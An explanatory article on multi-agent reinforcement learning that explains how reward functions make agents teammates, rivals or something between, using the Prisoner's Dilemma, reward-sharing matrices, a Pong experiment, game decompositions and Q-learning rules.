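# Cooperation and competition in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents' relationships are defined and whether they can change during learning

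## Agents, rewards, and what makes a teammate or an opponent

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be robots fetching goods in one warehouse, which benefit from one another's success, or two programs playing chess, each of which benefits when the other fails. In most studies, the researcher decides before training starts whether the agents will cooperate or compete. Asking whether that relationship can change while the agents learn requires a few definitions, because "change" can mean several different things.

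### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far, usually by giving each available action a probability. An episode is one play from start to finish. Training consists of many episodes, and the learning algorithm uses the rewards from them to adjust the policy, without being told which actions were right.

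The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and it usually discounts later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of γ, as the weight on later rewards or as the probability that play continues after each step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An episode with a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step also lasts 10 steps on average.

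The standard theory for a single agent assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. A second learner breaks that assumption, since its behaviour shifts as it learns. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a model from game theory that has room for both learners. A Markov game (many authors say "stochastic game") consists of:

- a set of agents;
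- a set of states the environment can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents;
- a reward function for each agent.

At every step, all agents choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action moves the game to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's co-players are all the other agents, whether teammates or opponents. An agent often sees only part of the state and usually does not know its co-players' reward functions.

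The definition doesn't specify teams. Whether two agents are on the same side depends on their reward functions, and a small change to those functions can reverse it. Albrecht and colleagues use a game in which robots of different skill levels collect apples on a grid. One or more robots next to an apple can collect it if their levels add up to at least the apple's level. In one version, every robot receives a reward of 1 whenever any apple is collected. In another, only the robots that collected the apple receive a reward. The map and the moves are the same in both versions, but in the second, a robot benefits from reaching the apples it can collect alone before the others do, while it still needs their help with higher-level apples.

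### Three classes of game

Researchers sort games by how the reward functions relate to one another.

- In a **common-reward** game all agents receive the same reward, as in the first version of the apple game.
- In a **zero-sum** game the rewards add up to zero, as in chess, where the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.
- In a **mixed-motive** game interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in the second version of the apple game.

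Many papers call the first two classes "cooperative" and "competitive", including *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that work with both images and text. These terms are slightly misleading because they describe the agents' rewards, not their behavior. Two agents in a "cooperative" game can get in each other's way throughout every episode. The textbook term "general-sum" is even looser. It puts no restriction on the rewards, so it includes the two extremes as well as everything between them.

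The extremes are popular partly because they make clear what a good policy would be. With a common reward, the agents need the joint policy with the highest return. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can look for the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent. Pant and Yu (2026) point out in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that neither approach works between these extremes, where the best policy depends on co-players who are neither partners nor enemies. They also treat the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous quantity.

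Knowing that a game is zero-sum determines who opposes whom only when there are two agents. With three, two can gain together while the third loses, and the rewards still add up to zero. In team games such as football, the rewards make the sides explicit because teammates share a common reward and the teams' rewards are opposed.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The most studied mixed-motive game has two players and a single decision. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. (In the story behind the name, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or confess.) Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents on it with the following payoffs, the agent's own first:

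| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

The four values have conventional letters: R = 2 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 0 the punishment for mutual defection, S = −2 the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone, and T = 4 the temptation to defect alone. With these values, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its co-player's by 4.

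An agent therefore gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 4 instead of 2, and if the co-player defects, it gets 0 instead of −2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can improve its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, because a cooperating agent always gains by switching to defection and a defecting agent always loses by switching to cooperation. Both agents then get 0, when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

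The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a family of games called social dilemmas, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines by their payoffs. Mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be "greed", where exploiting a partner has a higher payoff than cooperating with them (T > R), or "fear", where mutual defection has a higher payoff than being exploited (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt, in which hunting the stag succeeds only if the partner joins in, has only fear.

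Repeating the game changes the analysis, but how much depends on whether the players know when it will end. Suppose they know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, cooperating cannot influence any later round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people do not play this way in long games of known length, except near the end. The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on.

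If there is always a chance of another round, the argument that works backward from the last round does not apply. In Baker's training runs, each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so γ, the chance of a further round, is 0.9. Suppose the co-player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of 20, from 2 per round over an average of 10 rounds. One that always defects gets 4 in the first round and nothing after that, and one that alternates between defection and cooperation can expect about 11.6. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat whenever the chance of a further round is at least one half.

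Repetition adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts, because permanent defection is still a best reply to permanent defection. Learning agents often converge to it. Baker's selfish agents, trained on this game, learned to defect all the time, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual defection as a frequent result when agents independently maximise their own rewards.

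In larger games, there may be no action labelled "defect". Leibo and colleagues built such a game, Gathering, where two agents earn a point for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Firing earns no points. A single shot hardly makes an agent a defector, so the researchers measured how often each policy fired and treated cooperativeness as a property of the whole policy and a matter of degree. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired more often. The reward rule was the same, but when there were few apples, each one an agent collected was closer to being a loss for the other.

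### What can change, and when

Han, Li and colleagues (2022) observe in *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most studies in the field define agents as teammates or enemies before the game and don't change these roles during it. Baker similarly pointed out in 2020 that the celebrated successes in Go, Dota, StarCraft and capture the flag all came from zero-sum contests between fixed sides, whereas people constantly have to work out when to cooperate. Pant and Yu (2026) still find that benchmarks have mostly been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive, though they list exceptions such as Gathering. None of them counted studies, and each was introducing an alternative, but three separate groups give similar descriptions of the field, and the best-known systems fit them.

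The criticism that researchers neglect mixed motives is separate from the criticism that they fix agents' relationships in advance, and a study can address the first without addressing the second. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agents have mixed motives, but the payoffs are the same in every round. Only how the agents will treat each other is left open. It therefore helps to distinguish three things that can change.

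The relationship between two agents depends on how far their rewards make one agent's gain a gain or loss for the other. Two taxi drivers who wait at the same rank compete for each fare, but if they agree to split the day's takings, each profits from the other's customers. A researcher makes the same change to the apple-collecting robots by switching from individual rewards to a shared reward. A role, by contrast, is the label "teammate" or "opponent" that a designer or the rules attach to an agent. The software behind Gathering can show a player in light blue to its teammates and in red to its opponents, but changing the colors would not change the rewards. Labels and rewards usually match, but the reward functions are the more reliable guide when judging a study, because "teammates" rewarded only for their own apples are in a mixed-motive game. Assigning roles may also restrict an agent's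 actions and influence its objectives, as Huh and Mohapatra (2023) note in their survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

**Beliefs about the rewards.** An agent can change its belief about who its teammates are while the relationship stays the same. A new employee may take a colleague for a competitor and learn a month later that they have shared a bonus all along. Han and colleagues say that many interactions among several parties begin with the question "who is on my team?", and they study it in Red-10, a card game in which players have to infer their teammates from the play. Discovering a partner during the game doesn't change the teams, which were set when the cards were dealt.

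An artificial agent's belief is just a set of probabilities. Suppose one of three co-players is the agent's partner, and a partner would let a certain card pass 60 per cent of the time but an opponent only 20 per cent. Before anyone moves, each co-player has a one-third chance of being the partner. When the first one lets the card pass, its chance rises to (1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2), which is 60 per cent. The agent's belief has changed even though every reward function has stayed the same. Han and colleagues present unknown and changing relationships as a single problem, but a method that works when relationships are unknown may not work when they change during play.

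**Stance** is how an agent behaves toward a particular co-player, whether by helping, ignoring or harming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who would both profit from helping with each other's harvest. Suppose they do so for years, until one fails to turn up and the other stays at home the following season. Their conduct has changed, but the corn is worth the same and each farmer always knew what the other stood to gain. Tit-for-tat also changes its stance in the Prisoner's Dilemma each time it answers a defection with a defection, while the payoffs stay at 2, 0, −2 and 4.

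An agent's stance can change within an episode or across training. Tit-for-tat can switch between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next, although its policy, the rule itself, never changes. Across training, the learning algorithm changes the policy, so an agent that cooperated with everyone early on may defect against everyone thousands of episodes later. Weis and colleagues observed both kinds of change in one experiment. Their agents played episodes of 100 rounds and received no information about whom they were facing. After training against a wide range of fixed strategies, an agent could work out its co-player's strategy from the moves so far and switch to the best reply before the episode ended, without any change to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The slower changes came from updates to the weights between batches of play.

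Rewards and beliefs can also change on either timescale. An experimenter might alter the rewards halfway through an episode or only between episodes, and agents must form new beliefs about who is whose partner with each new deal. If a recording shows one agent helping another for fifty steps and attacking it for the next fifty, the rewards may have switched at step fifty, the agent may have picked up evidence that the other was an opponent all along, or it may have been responding to an attack. If the recording splices together episodes from different stages of training, the two halves may come from different policies. The recording alone is not enough to distinguish these cases without the reward functions, a record of what the agent could observe, and the points at which its weights changed.

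## Writing the relationship into the rewards and measuring it

A designer who wants agents to be partners, rivals or something in between has to put that relationship into the numbers they learn from. The most general way is to keep the game's own rewards and train each agent on a weighted mix of them. The weights form a reward-sharing matrix, which has a row and a column for every agent. The entry wᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the weight that agent j's reward has in the training of agent i:

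training reward of agent i = wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + wᵢₙrₙ

Suppose three of the apple-collecting robots each get a reward of 1 for every apple of their own, and they finish an episode with 8, 2 and 2 apples. Different matrices turn this one episode into very different training rewards:

| Relationship | Robot 1's weights | Robot 2's weights | Robot 3's weights | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
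| All selfish | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Full common interest | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Robots 1 and 2 a team | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 5, 5, 2 |
| All rivals | 1/2, −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4, 1/2, −1/4 | −1/4, −1/4, 1/2 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 |

Selfish agents have the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Equal weights turn any game into a common-reward game. A team appears as a block of positive weights. Baker, who trained agents with such matrices, distinguishes "hard" teams, which share everything equally, from "soft" teams, whose members may put more or less weight on a teammate's reward than on their own. The zeros outside a block mean that agents are indifferent to the rewards of those outside their team. Robots 1 and 2 gain from robot 3's failures only because more apples are left for them, so a designer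 who wants the two sides to be hostile has to put negative weights between them.

Baker's method allows negative weights, but the experiments used none. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, used them and controlled the degree of rivalry with a single number, α. An agent's own reward has weight 1 − α, and the average reward of its co-players has weight −α. The last row of the table has α = 1/2, which makes the training rewards sum to zero in any game. With a smaller α, the agents can still all gain together.

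The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. Robot 1 can count robot 2's apples while robot 2 counts only its own. The matrix also doesn't have to preserve the total reward. Baker makes each row add up to 1, so an agent's training reward is a weighted average of the original rewards. But if all three robots put their whole weight on robot 1, its 8 apples count three times and the training rewards add up to 24, twice what the robots collected. The extra reward is harmless in a simulation but impossible in a contract, where somebody has to pay it. Willis, Du and colleagues are interested in contracts in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), so they require the shares of each agent's reward to add up to 1.

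Researchers usually choose the weights by hand, though Baker drew them at random and the agents in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) set their own. The pattern of weights can matter as well as their size. According to *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), Haeri had earlier compared six ways of linking three agents through their rewards and found that the links affected what the agents learned. That comparison covered only cooperative tasks.

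### How much sharing makes cooperation pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of the weights follows from simple algebra. Take the same payoffs as before (R = 2, P = 0, S = −2, T = 4). Let each agent give weight w to the other's reward and 1 − w to its own. An agent that cooperates with a defector then has a training reward of (1 − w)(−2) + 4w, or 6w − 2. The other cases work the same way:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
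|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 6w − 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 4 − 6w | 0 |

If the co-player cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 > 4 − 6w. If the co-player defects, cooperating is better when 6w − 2 > 0. Both conditions simplify to w > 1/3, so above that value cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the co-player does.

The two conditions agree because cooperating always costs the agent 2 and always gives the co-player 4. At w = 1/3, the agent's training reward is 2 if the co-player cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever the agent itself does. For any game with a fixed cost c and a fixed benefit b, the same calculation gives w > c/(b + c).

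An agent's threshold depends only on its own row of the matrix. Suppose one agent has w = 1/2 and the other has w = 0. The sharing agent cooperates, the selfish agent defects, and they score −2 and 4 in the original game. But the sharing agent's training reward is 1, so its learning curve can look healthy while the selfish agent exploits it. Readers need the original rewards as well as the training rewards to judge such a study.

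Sharing also removes permanent mutual defection as an equilibrium of the repeated game when w is above one third, because an agent facing a permanent defector then does better by cooperating in every round.

Willis and colleagues turned this threshold into a measure of how hard cooperation is in a given game. Their "self-interest level" is the upper limit on the share of its own reward that each agent can keep with cooperation still dominant. At the limit itself, agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A high level means that agents need to share only a little. The level is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, for the payoffs above, and 3/4 for Willis and colleagues' version of the dilemma, in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the other player 3.

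With three or more agents, it also matters who shares with whom. Willis and colleagues built two three-player dilemmas in which defecting earns 1, as before. In the first, a cooperator's gift of 3 is split between the other two players. In the second, the players form a ring and the whole gift goes to the next player. If everyone must share equally with everyone else, the level is 3/5 in both games. In the ring, though, a player can keep 3/4 of its reward and give the remaining quarter to the one player whose cooperation benefits it. A player that cooperates then gives up 3/4 of a point and gets back a quarter of its gift of 3, which is also 3/4. Sharing with only one player doesn't let players keep more in the first game, because each depends on both of the others.

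### Pong: changing the reward in small steps

This kind of calculation gives the best choice for a given reward, but it doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find that choice, or that their behaviour will change gradually as the reward does. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), an early experiment with deep reinforcement learning, tested what happens when the relationship between two agents moves from competition to cooperation in small steps.

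The agents played the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball back. Each agent controlled its paddle with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the screen image and estimates the future reward from each possible action. Each network learned independently from its own reward and affected the other only through the game.

An agent that missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 down to −1. At +1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so they have a common reward and do best by keeping it in play forever. At each setting the agents trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps and then played ten test games, with these average results:

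| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
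| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Although the reward changed in equal steps, rally length changed unevenly. As the incentive to compete weakened, rallies first fell from about 7 bounces to 4.3. They had recovered only to 6.2 at ρ = −0.5, and at the next step they were 66 times as long. At ρ = −0.5, both agents lose half a point or more whenever the ball goes out, yet their rallies are similar in length to those in ordinary Pong.

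The agents produced long rallies by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball straight across, without touching the walls. The edge helped because the agents still made occasional random moves, and a paddle at the edge can stray in only one direction. The agents settled into this pattern in some exchanges and not in others, which is why the spreads are about as large as the averages. The average of 410 bounces is therefore a poor guide to the length of a typical rally.

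Serving changed at a different value of ρ. After a score, the game waits for the scoring player to launch the ball, and if that player never chooses to, a random move launches it after a little over 400 frames on average. Serving times reached that level at ρ = 0, where play can no longer bring any positive reward. A researcher who measured only serving would conclude that the agents stopped competing between +0.5 and 0, rather than between −0.5 and −0.75 as the rallies suggest.

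The experiment is only weak evidence for exactly where the jump occurs. The ten random seeds varied only the test games, so the spreads do not show how much the results would have changed if the agents had been trained again. The algorithm also had a known tendency to overestimate returns. In ordinary Pong, two equally good players should each expect about 0, but both networks usually predicted around 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues thought that better estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. The experiment does establish that agents trained at the two ends of a scale are a poor guide to how agents trained in the middle will behave.

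### Splitting a game into teamwork and conflict

Someone who takes over an existing environment has the reverse problem. The rewards are already there, and the question is how far they put the agents on the same side. For two players, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, answer it by splitting the game into two simpler ones. If an agent gets x and its co-player gets y, then:

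x = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)/2

y = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)/2

The term (x + y)/2 is the same for both players and forms a team game. The term (x − y)/2 is a gain for one and an equal loss for the other, so it forms a zero-sum game. Every two-player game has exactly one such split. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it looks like this:

| Agent, co-player | Original payoffs | Team part, for each | Zero-sum part |
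|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2, 4 | 1 | −3, 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, −2 | 1 | 3, −3 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

An agent always gains 1 by cooperating in the team part and 3 by defecting in the zero-sum part. The difference is the 2 that an agent loses by cooperating in the original game.

The split also shows how a reward-sharing matrix changes a game. When each agent gives weight w to the other's reward, the team part stays the same and the zero-sum part is multiplied by 1 − 2w. Cooperation becomes the better choice when 3(1 − 2w) < 1, which gives the same condition as before, w > 1/3. At w = 1/2, only the team part remains. With two agents, Wang and colleagues' rivalry weight does the opposite, shrinking the team part and leaving the zero-sum part unchanged.

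Sharing rewards therefore cannot create a common interest where a game has none. Ordinary Pong has no team part, because the scorer's +1 and the loser's −1 always cancel out. If the two players shared their rewards equally, both would always get 0 and have nothing to learn from. To make Pong cooperative, Tampuu and colleagues had to change the rewards themselves.

Kalai and Kalai use the two parts to calculate what each player should get if the players can make a binding agreement. This amount is called the "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive. It is the highest payoff in the team part plus the value of the zero-sum part, which is what a player can guarantee itself there against the best opposing play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team part has a maximum of 2, and the zero-sum part has a value of 0 because both players defect in it. Each player's coco value is therefore 2, the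 same as the payoff for mutual cooperation.

In a lopsided game, the zero-sum part determines who compensates whom. Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors, each choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and if they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Acting independently, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 goes to the airport. The team value is half of that, $340 each, and the zero-sum part has a value of $100 in vendor 1's favour. Adding $100 to vendor 1's half and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives coco values of $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 of the $600 it earns at the beach, on top of the $80 vendor 2 earns at the airport.

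Without the payment, vendor 2 would earn $80 at the airport instead of $100 at the beach, so it would have no reason to go. Rong and Halpern (2018) point out in *Cooperative Equilibrium* that players can't always achieve the coco value without side payments. Most learning agents can't pay each other or commit to an agreement, so the coco value measures what an agreement would be worth to them but poorly predicts what they will do.

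The method is also harder to apply to larger groups. The split extends to more players, but zero-sum games with three or more players have no simple equivalent of the guaranteed value, as Kalai and Kalai (2010) note in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a related value for strategic games, which equals the coco value when there are two players.

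### Separating what affects a choice from what doesn't

If a designer adds 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team part goes up by 10 in every cell, but neither agent has any new reason to cooperate. Comparing the sizes of the team part and the zero-sum part can therefore be misleading. Candogan and colleagues published a different decomposition in 2011 that sets such irrelevant amounts aside. It divides a game into three components:

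- The **non-strategic** part contains payoffs that depend only on what the other players do.
- The **potential** part is a game in which one shared function tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever a player switches actions, its own payoff changes by as much as the function does.
- The **harmonic** part contains cyclical conflict, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the outcome, one of them would rather have chosen differently.

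For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the calculation starts with averages. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 2 or 4 depending on its own choice, an average of 3. If the co-player defects, the agent gets −2 or 0, an average of −1. Those averages are the non-strategic part, and the rest depends on the agent's own choice:

| Agent, co-player | Agent's payoff | Non-strategic part | Potential part | Harmonic part |
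|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When one agent cooperates, the other gains 4. All of this benefit appears in the non-strategic column, as the rise from −1 to 3. The recipient's own choice can't affect the benefit, so the benefit gives it no reason to prefer either action. The only remaining incentive is a gain of 2 from defecting, and the harmonic part is zero.

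The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a potential game, a class that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, treat as the counterpart of full cooperation. Because the game is the standard example of failed cooperation, this description fits only in the narrow sense that both agents' incentives lead to the same outcome, mutual defection. In Kalai and Kalai's split of the same game, the zero-sum part outweighs the team part.

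The two decompositions suit different purposes. Chen and colleagues wanted to know when fictitious play converges. In this simple learning process, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past actions. It converges in potential games and in harmonic games, but not in every mixture of the two. Non-strategic payoffs don't change best replies, so leaving them out doesn't affect this analysis. But the non-strategic part of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the most important part for judging whether agents can gain from each other's help.

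Both decompositions depend on the units of reward. Suppose the player who wins when the coins match now wins or loses 2 each time, while the other still plays for 1. Neither has a reason to play differently, and in the only equilibrium both still choose at random with equal chances. But as Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) show in *Decomposition of Games*, the game, which was entirely harmonic, now has harmonic payoffs of 3/2 and a potential part that makes up the rest. Kalai and Kalai's formula gives the same numbers, with a team part in which both players supposedly gain 1/2 from a match. A program that rescales each agent's rewards separately could accidentally create this apparent common interest.

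The sharing threshold has the same weakness. Doubling only the co-player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the agent's threshold from 1/3 to 1/5, because its cooperation now reduces its own reward by 2 and increases the co-player's by 8. The co-player's threshold rises to 1/2, because its cooperation reduces its own reward by 4 and increases the agent's by 4. Multiplying both agents' rewards by the same number changes neither threshold. All three methods therefore need rewards in a common unit, which is easy when both agents are rewarded for collecting apples and much harder when one is rewarded for speed and the other for safety.

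Duplicate actions are a problem only for the potential-harmonic decomposition, not for Kalai and Kalai's split. When Abdou and colleagues added a second, identical way for one player to choose tails in matching pennies, the game was effectively unchanged, but its potential and non-strategic parts were no longer zero. This matters in environments where several buttons do the same thing. Abdou and colleagues correct for it by weighting the actions so that copies share the weight of the original.

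### Scoring thousands of games automatically

These methods require a table of payoffs, which few video-game environments have. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) needed a score that a program could calculate for a huge number of games. Their environment, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds and gives each player a goal built from simple facts, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere". A player receives a reward of 1 at every time step when its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

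The program lists the possible combinations of true and false for these facts and counts how many of them reward each player:

competitiveness = combinations that reward some players but not all ÷ combinations that reward at least one player

A competitiveness of 0 means the players always receive rewards together, and 1 means they never do. If both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, competitiveness is 0. In hide and seek, where one player's goal is to see the other and the other's goal is not to be seen, it is 1.

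Suppose that one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid. There are four combinations: both goals met, only the first player's, only the second player's, and neither. Three of them reward somebody and two of those reward only one player, so competitiveness is 2/3, even though each player could complete its task while ignoring the other. The formula counts independence as competition, so a researcher who selected games with scores above 1/2 as "competitive" would include many in which the players' goals don't conflict.

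The formula works for any number of players, but it reduces their relationships to one number. If two of three players always receive rewards together and the third receives them only when the other two don't, the score is 1, the same as for a game that rewards only one player at a time. The formula also gives every combination of facts equal weight, however often the players reach it.

One advantage of the score is that it changes smoothly. Stooke and colleagues proved that a small change to one player's goal can change competitiveness only by a limited amount. This guarantee does not extend to behaviour, as the Pong results show. The score depends only on the agents' goals, so two agents that constantly knock each other out of the game get the same score as two with the same goals that keep to opposite corners.

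### Measuring a game by training agents in it

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the sharing threshold from the behaviour of trained agents, which needs more computation. It uses three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer are left in a patch and not at all once the patch is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean.

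The researchers began with selfish agents and added players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apple patches alive, but groups of five to seven depleted them. An agent keeps the whole value of an apple it picks but bears only a fraction of the loss from slower regrowth, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. They then continued training these selfish policies while reducing in steps the share of its reward that each agent kept and dividing the rest equally among its co-players. The estimated self-interest level was the largest share at which the group's total reward was statistically no worse than the best they measured.

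That share was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent's own apple counts two and a half times as much to it as an apple picked by a co-player. In Clean Up, selfish agents had left the river as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, because it received a share of the reward from everyone else's.

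These figures depend on both the environment and the learning method. The selfish starting point was deliberately difficult. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish group habits to overcome, reached cooperation even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. Each estimate comes from only five training runs per setting, and Willis and colleagues say more runs or longer training might change it a little.

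Sharing rewards did not raise the group's total in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, which turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom is worth 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one is worth 2, split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when its co-players eat the new ones. This makes green the better choice even for an entirely selfish agent, although red gives it a larger immediate reward.

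The agents learned this only when the researchers introduced them gradually. When all five trained together from the start, they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less than they could have. The reward for eating green mushrooms came too many steps later for the algorithm to connect the two, though an observer would probably have blamed a conflict of interest.

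## Choosing a learning rule when roles are fixed and known

The mushroom-eating agents did badly even though their rewards favoured the better choice, so the learning rule matters as well as the rewards. Many rules assume something about what co-players will do, and if that assumption is wrong, agents can learn every payoff correctly and still play badly. A designer who knows which agents are teammates and which are opponents can choose a rule whose assumption fits, so the agents don't have to discover these roles themselves.

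### Valuing the next state

Most of the classical rules extend Q-learning, which keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well from then on. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and reached a new state s′, and it updates the entry for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′)]

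The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate. V(s′), the value of the next state, is the highest entry for s′. If the old entry is 5, the reward is 1 and the next state has a value of 10, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 9), or 5.5.

An agent can use this rule among other learners by treating them as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, object that the value of an action then depends on what the co-players are doing, which the table doesn't record. An agent that can see its co-players' actions can instead keep a separate entry for every joint action:

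Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)]

This leaves the value of the next state undefined. The highest entry for s′ may depend on a co-player choosing a particular action, and the agent controls only its own. Each classical rule fills the gap with a different assumption:

| Rule | Value of the next state | Assumed behaviour of the co-player | What the agent needs besides its own reward |
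|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, foe-Q | The highest average the agent can guarantee | Picks whatever is worst for the agent | The co-player's actions |
| Friend-Q | The highest entry for any joint action | Picks whatever is best for the agent | The co-player's actions |
| Nash-Q | The agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium | Plays its part in the same equilibrium | The co-player's actions and rewards, and a way to choose between equilibria |
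| Correlated-Q | The agent's payoff in a correlated equilibrium | Follows the same shared signal | The same as Nash-Q, plus the signal |

Littman proposed minimax-Q in 1994 for two-player zero-sum games. Its value function is:

V₁(s) = max over π of min over a₂ of Σ π(a₁)Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

Here π gives a probability to each of the agent's own actions. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, while equal probabilities guarantee an average of 0 against every opponent. The agent finds the best probabilities with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Solving a linear program at every learning step makes the rule slow, but in games where the players take turns, simply comparing actions is enough.

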